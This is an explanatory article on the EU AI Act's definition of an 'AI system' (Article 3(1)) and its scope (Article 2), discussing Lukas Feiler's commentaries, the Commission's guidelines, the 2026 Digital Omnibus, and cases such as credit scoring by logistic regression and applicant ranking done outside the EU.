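# Lukas Feiler and his co-authors on what counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act, and on whom the Act covers

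## The two legal questions and Feiler's commentaries on them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a full draft in April 2021. According to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal scholar's note on how the Act came about, the European Parliament and the member states' governments then disagreed on several points, including the Act's scope, and compromised only in December 2023. The final text followed in June 2024. As a regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it.

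Lukas Feiler, a technology lawyer in Vienna, co-wrote two commentaries on the Act and a chapter in a third. A commentary is a reference book that explains the wording of a law article by article. Two early provisions determine whether the rest of the Act applies to a given company or person. Article 3(1) defines an "AI system", roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Article 2 sets out whom the Act covers and where, and excludes some uses, such as purely military ones.

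Recruitment tools are among the Act's high-risk uses, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants faces some of the heaviest duties in the Act if a trained model produces the ranking. If the software only lists applicants by years of experience, the company can argue that it sells no AI system. If that argument succeeds, the Act's duties do not apply, however unfair the ranking, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still do. If it fails, Article 2 determines whether the Act covers the company, based on largely non-technical facts: who supplies the software, where people use its output, and for what purpose.

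General-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products, do not fit this order neatly. The Act regulates them separately, so a maker covered by Article 2 can owe duties before anyone has turned its model into a system.

### Duties, providers and deployers

Counting as an AI system does not by itself bring much regulation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sorts systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and guiding a surgical robot. Systems at the third level mainly have to meet transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission expects most systems to pose limited risk or none.

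Even at the lowest risk level, one duty applies to everyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system. Article 4 requires "AI literacy", meaning that staff who work with AI systems should understand them. The definition therefore matters somewhat even to a company with a harmless AI tool, and much more to a company with a risky one.

Most duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an online copy of the Act's first chapter, gives both definitions in full, along with those of importers, distributors and others in the supply chain.

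The company that sells the ranking software is a provider, and the employer that runs it on real applications is a deployer. One organisation can be both. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use in the EU. A retailer that commissions a chatbot from a contractor and runs it under the retailer's own brand is also both. Providers of high-risk systems have heavier obligations (risk management, technical documentation, an assessment before the product goes on sale), so organisations benefit from knowing their role early.

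### Fines

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the whole law, lists the maximum fines. They are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties and for breaches by providers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For a large company, the higher of the two figures applies, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice and up to €60 million for breaching most other duties.

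Small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower figure instead. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, partly extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for an ordinary breach, down from €15 million. The relief does not apply to the banned practices, for which the maximum is still €35 million.

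These are upper limits, and authorities will often stay far below them. But a provider that wrongly decides its high-risk product is not an AI system will carry out no assessment, keep no technical file and register nothing, and so will breach several duties at once without noticing. An overly cautious company that treats every spreadsheet macro as AI will pay for compliance work that the Act does not require.

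### What the 2026 amendments changed, and what applies now

The amending law, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to its preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. The original timetable, preserved in Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), ended in August 2027, and the current one ends a year later.

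| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope, definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark synthetic content, for generators on the market before August 2026 |
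| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for systems that are high-risk as regulated products or as safety components of them |

As of December 2026, the definition and Article 2 already determine who must obey the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the literacy duty. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the Omnibus suspended none of the duties already in application. The Omnibus did soften the literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy; now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level.

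If a provider lawfully puts a single unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model are exempt from the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The seller of the ranking software therefore has until 2 December 2027 to launch a version it can keep selling unaltered.

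The Omnibus left Article 3(1) alone. It also left alone Article 2(1), the list of people and organisations that the Act covers. As the Official Journal shows, the changes to these two articles lie elsewhere:

- Article 2(2) concerns high-risk AI in certain products, such as aircraft and cars, that have their own safety laws. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to it directly. The paragraph has new cross-references, and the Omnibus moved machinery into this group by amending an annex. The maker of an industrial robot will find most of its AI duties in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission has to supplement in time for August 2028.
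- Article 2(7), on data protection law, now makes room for a new provision that lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.
- Article 2(13) is new. Where other product legislation protects people at least as well, the Commission is to limit specific high-risk duties, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the rules.
- Article 3(14) has a narrower definition of "safety component", which affects whether a system is high-risk but has no bearing on whether it is an AI system. Two further definitions, of small and medium-sized enterprises and of small mid-caps, follow it.

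Eduverse reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which incorporates these changes. Consolidated versions are provided for convenience, and only the Official Journal is authentic. The machinery change is the most likely to mislead readers of older books, because it narrows the Act's direct reach without changing the list in Article 2(1).

### Feiler and his co-authors

Feiler is a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie in Vienna, where he leads the office's AI desk and a practice group covering data, technology and trade. His profile, Baker McKenzie's *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, describes a litigator who mostly defends companies. He represented Google before the EU Court of Justice in case C‑376/22. According to the firm, the judgment gave the member state where an online provider is established exclusive authority to regulate it. He has acted in more than 25 cases against the privacy campaigner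 Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. He also represented a financial services company fighting a demand that it disclose the logic of its AI-powered money-laundering checks. Before turning to law, he worked in Vienna, Leeds and New York, writing software and running computer systems. He also teaches data protection and AI law at the University of Vienna and at Sigmund Freud University Vienna.

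Feiler is a former programmer, so he is well placed to judge where ordinary programming ends and inference begins, which is the hard part of Article 3(1). But many of his clients would gain from narrow readings of the Act. That does not show that he favours such readings, and his co-authors are not all practising lawyers. Nikolaus Forgó is a law professor at the University of Vienna. Beat König is an associate in Baker McKenzie's Austrian firm and also works on technology disputes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Beat König*. The third co-author, Michaela Nebel, worked on the most recent book.

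Three books contain their work on the Act:

- *KI-VO* (2024), in German, by Feiler and Forgó, from the publisher Verlag Österreich. An advertisement in Facultas' *Wissen 1 2025* (2025), a magazine for customers, gives its length as 656 pages and promises clear statements on open questions.
- *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary* (November 2024), from Wolters Kluwer, with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, Forgó and Peggy Valcke as editors and more than eighty contributors. Feiler and König wrote the chapter on Article 3, which begins on page 48 and runs to just under forty pages. Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt wrote the chapter on Article 2.
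- *The EU AI Act: A Commentary* (October 2025), from Globe Law and Business, by Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025), about 500 pages long. It treats scope in its introduction on pages 23 to 28, Article 2 on pages 70 to 84 and Article 3 on pages 85 to 124.

So the Wolters Kluwer volume is evidence of Feiler's view of the definition but not of his view of Article 2, which he discusses with Forgó and Nebel in the Globe book. That book's introduction divides the Act's scope into four parts: which types of AI it covers, to whom it applies, where, and from when. Feiler, Forgó and Nebel therefore treat the definition of an AI system as part of the same inquiry as Article 2. They then present the Act as product regulation, a theme that the advertisement for the German book also highlights. This explains some of the Act's vocabulary. "Placing on the market", for example, comes from EU product safety law,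 where it has long marked the moment at which a toy or a lift comes under the rules.

Both English books predate the Omnibus. Their commentary on Articles 3(1) and 2(1) still applies to the wording in force, but their pages on timing, literacy and safety components describe law that has since changed. The discussion of the term "AI system" is probably brief, since the forty pages on Article 3 have to cover more than sixty definitions.

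All three are commercial books, and the hardback of Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025) costs £195 from the publisher. The tables of contents and publishers' descriptions are free to read, but they show only who wrote on which article, not how they interpret any phrase in it. The Act, its amendments and the Commission's guidelines are also free. Readers without the books can attribute a view on a particular word to Feiler only if he has published it elsewhere or another author quotes or cites it from the books.

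### Who decides what the words mean

Only the Act's articles and annexes are binding. The recitals that precede them are numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons. The unofficial guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but that courts and authorities read the articles in light of them. A judge can use a recital to choose between two meanings that an article's wording allows, but not to adopt one that the wording rules out.

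The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding either, and a court may disagree with them. Companies still follow them closely because the Commission also enforces parts of the Act, and its role has grown since July 2026 under the Omnibus, which strengthened the Commission's AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems. With some exceptions, however, the AI Office alone now supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and those within the largest online platforms and search engines, and it can impose fines in these cases. The Commission is therefore the likely enforcer for a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model.

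A commentary has no official standing and persuades by its arguments and its authors' reputation. Courts in Austria and Germany routinely consult and cite commentaries, while the EU Court of Justice rarely mentions them. According to the description of the Wolters Kluwer volume by Forgó, Pehlivan and Valcke, the book will likely shape how courts interpret the Act, but that is an advertising claim. Commentaries more plausibly influence the advice companies receive before a case reaches court. Because there is so little case law on the Act, a company's lawyers need something else to base their advice on, and a commentary that takes a clear position gives them a starting point.

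The EU Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Articles 2 and 3(1) for the whole Union. In a dispute over a national fine, a national court can refer a question of interpretation to it, and a court of last instance must in principle do so if the answer is in doubt. A company fined by the AI Office can challenge the fine directly before the EU's own courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

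## Which software counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in a single sentence, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements. Most of these elements exclude very little. Suppose a company's programmers write a payroll script that reads the hours each employee worked, applies tax bands and deductions, and orders the bank transfers. Few people would call this script AI, but it lacks only two of the elements, and one of those is optional.

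| Element in Article 3(1) | What it requires | Payroll script |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software; even quantum or biological computers qualify | Yes |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Yes, it works out the pay by itself |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, since self-learning in use is optional | No, but this does not matter |
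| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, or that emerge from training data or behaviour | Yes, an explicit one |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Learning, reasoning or modelling, beyond basic data processing | No |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Some output; the four types are only examples | Yes |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | A possible effect on objects, data or other software | Yes, money moves |

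Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, likewise points out that spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers that run on human-written rules are machine-based, have objectives and produce outputs that can influence something. That leaves autonomy, adaptiveness and inference as features that might distinguish AI from other software.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the OECD text and in the Act

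The EU legislature took most of the definition's wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Slides from the EDV-Gerichtstag (2023), a German forum on computing and law, reproduce the OECD definition in German. The first of its two sentences covers the machine, the objectives, the inference, the outputs and their influence. The second adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how adaptive they are after deployment. So a system can meet the OECD definition by satisfying the first sentence alone.

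The Act's definition is a single sentence, and autonomy and adaptiveness now come directly after "machine-based system". For autonomy this made a legal difference, at least on paper, because the Commission treats it as a necessary condition. Adaptiveness stayed optional because the definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it. Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use, and the Commission concludes that a system can qualify without it. Requiring adaptiveness would have an odd result, since a provider could train a model on millions of examples, freeze it the day before the sale, and owe nothing under the Act.

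An AI system must have some autonomy under the Act, but very little is enough. Recital 12 asks for "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the Commission, this excludes only systems that depend entirely on manual operation. A system still qualifies if a person types in the data and it then produces a result by itself. Villalobos-Quesada asks which software would fail such a test, and few examples come to mind. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, contrasts the Act with a classic account in AI research, on which an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perception and learning instead of its designer's knowledge. The payroll script would not count as autonomous on that account, but the Act's concept of autonomy is closer to plain automation.

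A book listed by the German bookseller Schweitzer Fachinformationen objects that the OECD wrote a policy statement and never intended it as a legal definition. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" supports this objection. It is a sensible description of a field of technology, but it doesn't set the minimum level of autonomy that a legal condition would need.

### Inference

The definition therefore depends mostly on "infers", a word with several technical meanings. Statisticians infer facts about a population from a sample, while machine-learning engineers use "inference" for running a finished model on new data. Recital 12 uses the term to cover both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". Almost every program obtains outputs, but far fewer derive a model.

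The Commission therefore stresses the word "how" and reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when a technique such as machine learning produces the method the system will later apply. Its first example is a spam filter. Developers supply emails labelled as spam or not spam, and the training procedure finds the patterns that separate them. Nobody writes the rule for recognising spam, whereas people wrote every step of the payroll script.

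The German text of the Act, reprinted in Ukrow's *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2025), fits this reading. It uses *ableiten* for both "infer" in Article 3(1) and "derive" in recital 12. The German and English versions are equally authentic, so a court would have some reason to treat deriving a model from data as a form of inferring.

Recital 12 names two families of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter reason from encoded knowledge or a symbolic description of the task. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The payroll script is clearly such a system. The Commission's guidelines also exclude it, because they class fixed human-programmed rules as basic data processing.

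A program can be very complex and still fall outside the Act. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. But even a simple program can be covered if it includes a small trained component. If the company adds a model trained on past fraud cases to flag suspicious overtime claims, it has an AI system, because the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions among its examples of such systems.

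Readers would need to check the paid commentaries by Feiler and his co-authors to see how they would classify a payroll script or any of the harder programs discussed below. The freely available debate is between the Commission and other scholars.

### An image classifier that no longer learns, and a chatbot

A hospital might use a classifier to detect tumours in scans. The developer trained it on images labelled by doctors and then fixed its parameters, so it will give the same result for the same scan next year. Under the Act's text and recital 12, it is an AI system because machine learning produced its method and adaptiveness is optional. The Commission reaches the same conclusion in its guidelines, which list both image classifiers and diagnostic systems trained on labelled medical images. It adds that the seven elements need not all be present in both the building phase and the use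 phase.

Villalobos-Quesada raises the possible counterargument that, because the Act regulates products on the market, what a system does after its release should perhaps count for more than how its developer made it. Villalobos-Quesada acknowledges that this argument is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's position. If only the use phase mattered, the Act would not cover much of the modern AI it was written to regulate, because once trained, a frozen neural network also just applies fixed numbers to its input.

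A chatbot built on a large language model is even easier to classify. Its model learned to predict the next piece of text from huge amounts of writing, which is one of the Commission's examples of self-supervised learning, and it generates "content", one of the four outputs in Article 3(1). So it qualifies under both the Act and the guidelines. The AI system is the whole chatbot, not the language model alone. Hermanns and colleagues explain that ChatGPT is an AI system that combines a general-purpose model with an interface and the other parts people need to use it.

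Not every chatbot is an AI system, though. A customer service window that offers four buttons and prints a prepared answer for each follows rules written by humans, so, like the payroll script, it is not an AI system.

### Expert systems

Expert systems are harder to classify because one half of recital 12 suggests they are AI systems and the other half suggests they are not. In older medical expert systems, doctors supply facts and rules ("if the patient has symptoms A and B, consider disease C"), and an inference engine chains them together to reach a diagnosis. The program reasons from encoded knowledge, which recital 12 lists as a form of inference. But people wrote all the rules, and recital 12 excludes systems whose rules come solely from people.

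Hermanns and colleagues try to resolve this with two imaginary systems for deciding asylum claims, neither of which learns from data. The first derives its decision directly by applying human-written rules to each case, and in their view is not AI. The second works out a method for deciding the case and then applies it, so it infers *how* to decide and would be AI. They doubt that anyone could build the second system, and an informal survey of logicians gave them no reason to think otherwise. If they are right, their test excludes almost everything in the logic-based category that the legislature deliberately included. Perhaps for that reason, they allow that expert systems drawing elaborate inferences from a large knowledge base might be an exception, and leave the point to future interpretation.

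They also report the contrary view of the legal scholar Krönke, who argues from the Act's purpose. A sufficiently complex set of rules can be as opaque to the people it affects as a trained model, and opacity is one of the risks the legislature wanted to address. This is a good reason to want such systems covered, but a weaker reason to think they are, because the recital expressly excludes them.

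In its guidelines, the Commission mostly treats expert systems as AI. It names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of logic- and knowledge-based AI, and it finds enough autonomy in an expert system that turns a person's input into a recommendation. But it later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what sets them apart. A developer of an expert system can still expect the Commission to treat it as AI. The Act's text and the recital alone leave the question open. The best argument for inclusion is that the engine can combine rules into a chain of reasoning that no expert wrote down, and so does more than execute operations that people specified.

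### A credit score from logistic regression

Logistic regression is a statistical method, much older than today's AI boom, for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a loan default. The analyst chooses some variables x₁ to xₙ, such as income and number of late payments, and assumes that the probability p has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)).

People choose the formula, and software then finds the values of b₀ to bₙ that best fit the outcomes of past loans. Banks often convert the result into a scorecard. In an example from Poretschkin, an applicant with a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 gets −3 points for income and −13 for one payment that was 30 to 59 days late, for a total of −16. An applicant earning between 7,000 and 10,000 a month gets 3 points for income and 8 for having no such late payments, for a total of 11.

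The scorecard resembles the payroll script in that a clerk could do this addition on paper, but its points have a different origin. An applicant whose income is missing gets 2 points, while one who earns 6,000 gets none. A loan officer would be unlikely to invent that rule, which looks like a pattern in past data.

There is a good case under the text and recital 12 that the credit score comes from an AI system. The numbers were not "defined solely by natural persons", and fitting them to past loans is a way of learning from data how to achieve an objective. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and Poretschkin notes that lenders often use logistic regression for it. This suggests that lawmakers had such systems in mind but does not prove it, because the annex applies only to systems that already meet the definition.

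The drafting history is ambiguous too. The Commission's original proposal had an annex of AI techniques that included statistical methods in general. Critics complained that the annex would cover much conventional software. A later compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced the annex with recitals that named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final text names no such methods. Lawmakers may have changed their minds about regression, or they may just have decided not to list techniques.

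The guidelines are where the trouble starts. In paragraph 42 the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate long-established ways of doing it, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". There are at least three ways to read this:

- Regression models are not AI systems. This is how the paragraph looks at first sight, and it would take the credit score outside the Act.
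- The exclusion covers only tools that make regressions faster to compute, and leaves the regressions themselves alone. Villalobos-Quesada considers this the likely meaning.
- The paragraph is too confused to settle the matter, so that fitting a model's numbers to data may still count as inference. Poretschkin regards this as arguable.

The second reading fits the grammar best, since the Commission's examples in the surrounding paragraphs are tools that speed up other calculations. But the Commission then explains the exclusion by saying that "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing, which sounds like a remark about regression. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes that the guidelines will be updated as necessary, and the Commission's paragraph on this exclusion is an obvious one to revise first.

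To make borderline cases comparable, Poretschkin grades systems by how much of their method comes from data. The scale covers only learning systems, so it does not help with expert systems.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Fixed rules |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | A choice among structures that people defined | Automatic selection of variables |
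| 3 | The structure itself | Decision trees |
| 4 | The features through which the system represents its input | Deep neural networks, large language models |

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, the threshold lies above level 1, so level 3 is safely inside the definition and level 2 is in doubt. If fitting numbers is enough to qualify, the threshold lies at level 1. A bank cannot answer the question just by naming its model, because banks that use the same model may be at different levels of the scale. Two banks may both use logistic regression, but one has analysts pick every variable, while the other lets software pick them from a pool of hundreds, which puts its system at level 2. For this reason Poretschkin insists on examining the whole process by which a bank arrives at its score, including the part that human experts play.

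Villalobos-Quesada tested a real regression system, SPIDeRR, against all seven elements. It estimates a person's probability of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables for clinical reasons, software fitted the coefficients, and the model has been fixed since. Villalobos-Quesada finds inference during development but very little in use, doubts that the system is autonomous once deployed, and reaches no final verdict. The doubt about autonomy seems overdone. SPIDeRR waits for a user to fill in the questionnaire and request a result, but it then generates the output by itself, which the Commission accepts even when the input is manual. The uncertainty about inference is real, and a lender faces it too.

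### The Commission's four exclusions

Paragraph 42 is part of a passage in which the Commission excludes four groups of software from the definition. Its general reason is that some systems can infer only narrowly, because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

- **Mathematical optimisation.** A weather model may use machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds, so that an established physical simulation runs faster. The Commission reasons that the learned part improves computing performance and does not change how the system makes decisions. Long and settled use is a further indication that a system belongs here.
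- **Basic data processing.** Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards follow explicit instructions or present data, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.
- **Classical heuristics.** A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula that people wrote. It needs no training data, and the Commission considers such programs less able to adapt and generalise than systems that learn.
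- **Simple prediction.** A shop may forecast tomorrow's sales from the average of past sales. The Commission accepts that this can technically count as machine learning, but excludes it because a basic statistical rule performs just as well.

The exclusion of basic data processing is the least controversial of the four. It partly answers the earlier question about recruitment software, because a program that sorts applicants by years of experience does what a database does when it sorts records. The other three exclusions are harder to reconcile with the Act.

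Poretschkin points to a contradiction. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing, but in paragraph 42 the Commission describes models that have this capacity and yet do not go beyond basic data processing. The recital is not binding on its own, but it is the legislature's text. The Commission's general reason is also awkward, because a system's capacity to adjust its output sounds much like adaptiveness, which the Commission has just called optional. Article 3(1) does not mention long use, which is a poor guide anyway because neural networks are also decades old. Villalobos-Quesada observes that the Commission gives no performance threshold for simple prediction.

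The Commission excludes the chess program as a heuristic, but elsewhere in the same document it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI. A chess program of this kind is a search method, so its developer can find support in the document for either answer.

Still, the Commission had a reason to draw some line above level 0. The objection that regression also infers from data is correct, but it applies equally to the shop's average. The average of past sales is the number c that minimises the sum of the squared differences (yᵢ − c)² between c and each day's sales yᵢ, which makes it a linear regression with no variables. If fitting any number to data counts as inference, a shop that orders bread according to last month's average uses an AI system, and the recital's contrast with "simpler traditional software" loses much of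 its point. If only some fitting counts, someone has to decide how much is enough. The Act does not specify an amount, and the Commission relies on performance and custom, neither of which is in the definition. The Act's text seems to favour including credit scoring. Paragraph 42, which a lender might cite to stay outside the Act, is the weakest passage of a non-binding document.

### Does "infers" work as a test at all?

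According to the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024), Christiane Wendehorst and the AI expert Bernhard Nessler find so many ambiguities in the Act's definition of an AI system that distinguishing AI from similar systems becomes almost impossible. They propose a "three-factor approach" to fix the definition.

The most extreme version of this complaint is that even an automated spreadsheet could qualify. The argument relies on what recital 12 says about logic-based approaches. As Hermanns and colleagues observe, one could describe every program ever written as inferring from a symbolic representation of its task. A spreadsheet's formulas are such a representation, and the sheet produces new results whenever someone changes a cell. Hermanns and colleagues conclude that the recital needs a narrower reading, and they are surely right, because otherwise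 its exclusion of human-written rules would exclude nothing. The Commission also excludes standard spreadsheet software if it has no AI functions. But a spreadsheet can contain a regression. If an analyst fits a model of loan defaults to past loans in one sheet and uses it to score new applicants in the next, the file raises all the same questions as a bank's credit-scoring platform.

In 2024, Hermanns and colleagues thought that many working programmers would probably not have to deal with these questions, since most systems would learn from data in some form and so clearly be AI. Several of the same researchers have since become less optimistic. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" remains vague and ambiguous when applied to real software. One of their examples is COMPAS, which assesses an offender's risk of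 committing another crime. Technically simple software like this can still contribute to grave decisions about people, so a definition based on technical sophistication may miss important systems.

They also warn that companies could design products to fall just outside the law, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The danger is greatest where a rule-based system contains the results of statistical or machine-learning methods. A lender could fit a regression, copy the resulting points into a table of fixed rules, delete the regression software and present the table as ordinary programming. The word "solely" in recital 12 provides an argument against this, because data determined the numbers even though people typed in the rules. It is less clear whether that argument holds if a manager rounds the points, changes two of them and signs off the table as company policy.

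Meinel and colleagues would focus on "limited controllability" rather than technical complexity. This is attractive because it starts from a reason people worry about AI. But it would need its own threshold, and a court cannot substitute it for "infers", the word the legislature chose. At most, judges could use it to decide which of two possible meanings of that word better serves the Act's purpose.

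## Whom and what the Act leaves out

Software that meets the definition of an AI system can still fall outside the Act, because it has too little connection with the EU or because Article 2 excludes its purpose. Every system discussed from here on is assumed to meet that definition.

Feiler, Forgó and Nebel cover the Act's territorial scope in less than a page of their introduction, according to the table of contents from Globe Law and Business, so any detail is presumably in their commentary on Article 2. Their views on the cases below are not free to read, and neither are those of Van Eecke and Regenhardt. Other lawyers have publicly debated most of these cases and disagree on several.

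### Three main routes into the Act

EU AI Act's *Article 2*, an online copy that sets the 2026 wording beside the old one, lists seven groups to whom the Act applies. Three of the entries matter most:

- providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based;
- deployers established or located in the EU;
- providers and deployers outside the EU, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

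The Act also applies to importers and distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name, representatives of foreign providers, and affected persons in the EU.

The rules on market supply and on EU deployers follow traditional product safety law. The blog post *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* points out that the output rule is new. That rule applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, so an American lab that keeps its model off the EU market does not take on a model provider's obligations just because text from someone else's product reaches Europe.

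Article 2 does not restrict exports. Sousa e Silva (2024) observes in *The Artificial Intelligence Act* that a company can develop a system in the EU for use elsewhere, even for a purpose that the Act bans in Europe. The Act does not cover an Austrian developer that sells only to American employers. But an Austrian employer that uses the same tool to fill a post in Chicago is a deployer established in the EU, and the Act makes no exception for decisions that take effect abroad.

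### An applicant ranking made in the United States

Suppose a US firm has built software that ranks job applicants. An Austrian employer emails it a batch of CVs, and the firm runs the software on its own servers and sends back a ranked list. *FAQ on the AI Act* (Vasella, 2024) counts online access to a system as placing it on the market, so the firm would have supplied the EU market if it had given the employer a login instead. Here the employer receives only the list, so it can argue that it is not using an AI system and is therefore not a deployer. Without the output rule, the Act might cover neither the firm nor the employer, even though a high-risk system is helping to decide who gets a job in Austria.

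Recital 22 describes almost exactly this arrangement, in which a company in the EU contracts out an activity to a company elsewhere. The contractor uses a high-risk system to perform the activity, processes data from the EU and returns only the output. The legislature wanted to stop companies from avoiding the Act in this way, so the US firm is covered.

The firm's duties are less clear. It runs the system, so it is at least a deployer. The heavier duties fall on providers, and the definition of a provider requires placing a system on the EU market or putting it into service in the EU. Read literally, this excludes a firm whose system never leaves the United States, and the word "providers" in the output rule applies to no one.

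Vasella rejects that result for several reasons. Recital 22 expressly extends the Act to systems that nobody has marketed, put into service or used in the EU. If a provider had to supply the EU market anyway, the output rule would add nothing for providers. Some deployer duties also make sense only if the provider has met its own. A deployer cannot keep a system's logs, for example, if nobody built the system to produce them. Vasella also suggests that the definition may require market supply only from companies that have a system developed for them, not from those that develop their own. This is a strained reading, and Vasella concedes that the opposite one is more obvious at first glance. The other arguments are strong enough without it, and the US firm should expect authorities to treat it as a provider.

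The ranking might reach the EU without the firm intending it. Article 2(1)(c) requires only that the output "is used" in the EU, but recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there.

| Version of the case | Under "is used" | Under "intended to be used" |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sends the ranking to an Austrian employer | Covered | Covered |
| A Chicago client forwards its ranking to a subsidiary in Vienna, which hires from it, and the firm knows nothing of this | Covered | Not covered |
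| The Chicago client does the same although its contract forbids use in the EU | Covered | Probably not covered |
| An applicant living in Vienna seeks a job in Chicago, and the employer there uses the ranking | Not covered | Not covered |

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, calls the difference between the two wordings material. Law firms' summaries of the Act also differ on this point. In its *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*, Bird & Bird gives the test as whether output is "intended to be used" in the EU, while Freshfields gives it as whether output is used there. A US firm that relied on only one of these summaries could get the Vienna subsidiary case wrong.

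Among the commentators, Sousa e Silva takes the broadest view, that any minimal contact with the EU is enough for the Act to apply, including an effect on people there. That would cover even the Chicago vacancy, because the disappointed applicant lives in Vienna. The text does not support this view. The Act lists affected persons in the EU among those it applies to, but its rule for foreign companies depends on where someone uses the output, here Chicago.

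Vasella thinks that output counts as used in the EU only if it has a perceptible effect there and the provider or deployer directed it there. This threshold is still low, since a Swiss employee who emails AI-written text to a colleague in France probably meets it. The recipient must also use the output for its content. Someone who shows a chatbot's answer only to illustrate how chatbots work is hardly using it in this sense.

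The article's wording favours the broad view, since "is used" does not refer to anyone's state of mind, and a recital cannot add a condition that the article excludes. But without some limit, a client's unannounced email could make the US firm liable for skipping an assessment it should have carried out before release. A court could avoid this by treating "used in the Union" as use that the firm had reason to expect, judged from facts such as the addresses on the CVs, the currency of the salary and the client's known subsidiaries. A contractual ban on EU use would then protect a firm that had no sign of a breach, but not one that kept ranking applicants from Graz for jobs in Vienna. This reading seems the most sensible, but the law is unsettled, and a cautious firm will plan for the article's literal wording.

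Several paragraphs of Article 2 preserve other law rather than exclude anything from the Act. EU rules on data protection, consumer protection, product safety and the liability of online intermediaries continue to apply. Article 2(11) also allows member states to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, so Austria could impose stricter conditions on the employer than the Act does.

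### Military, defence and national security

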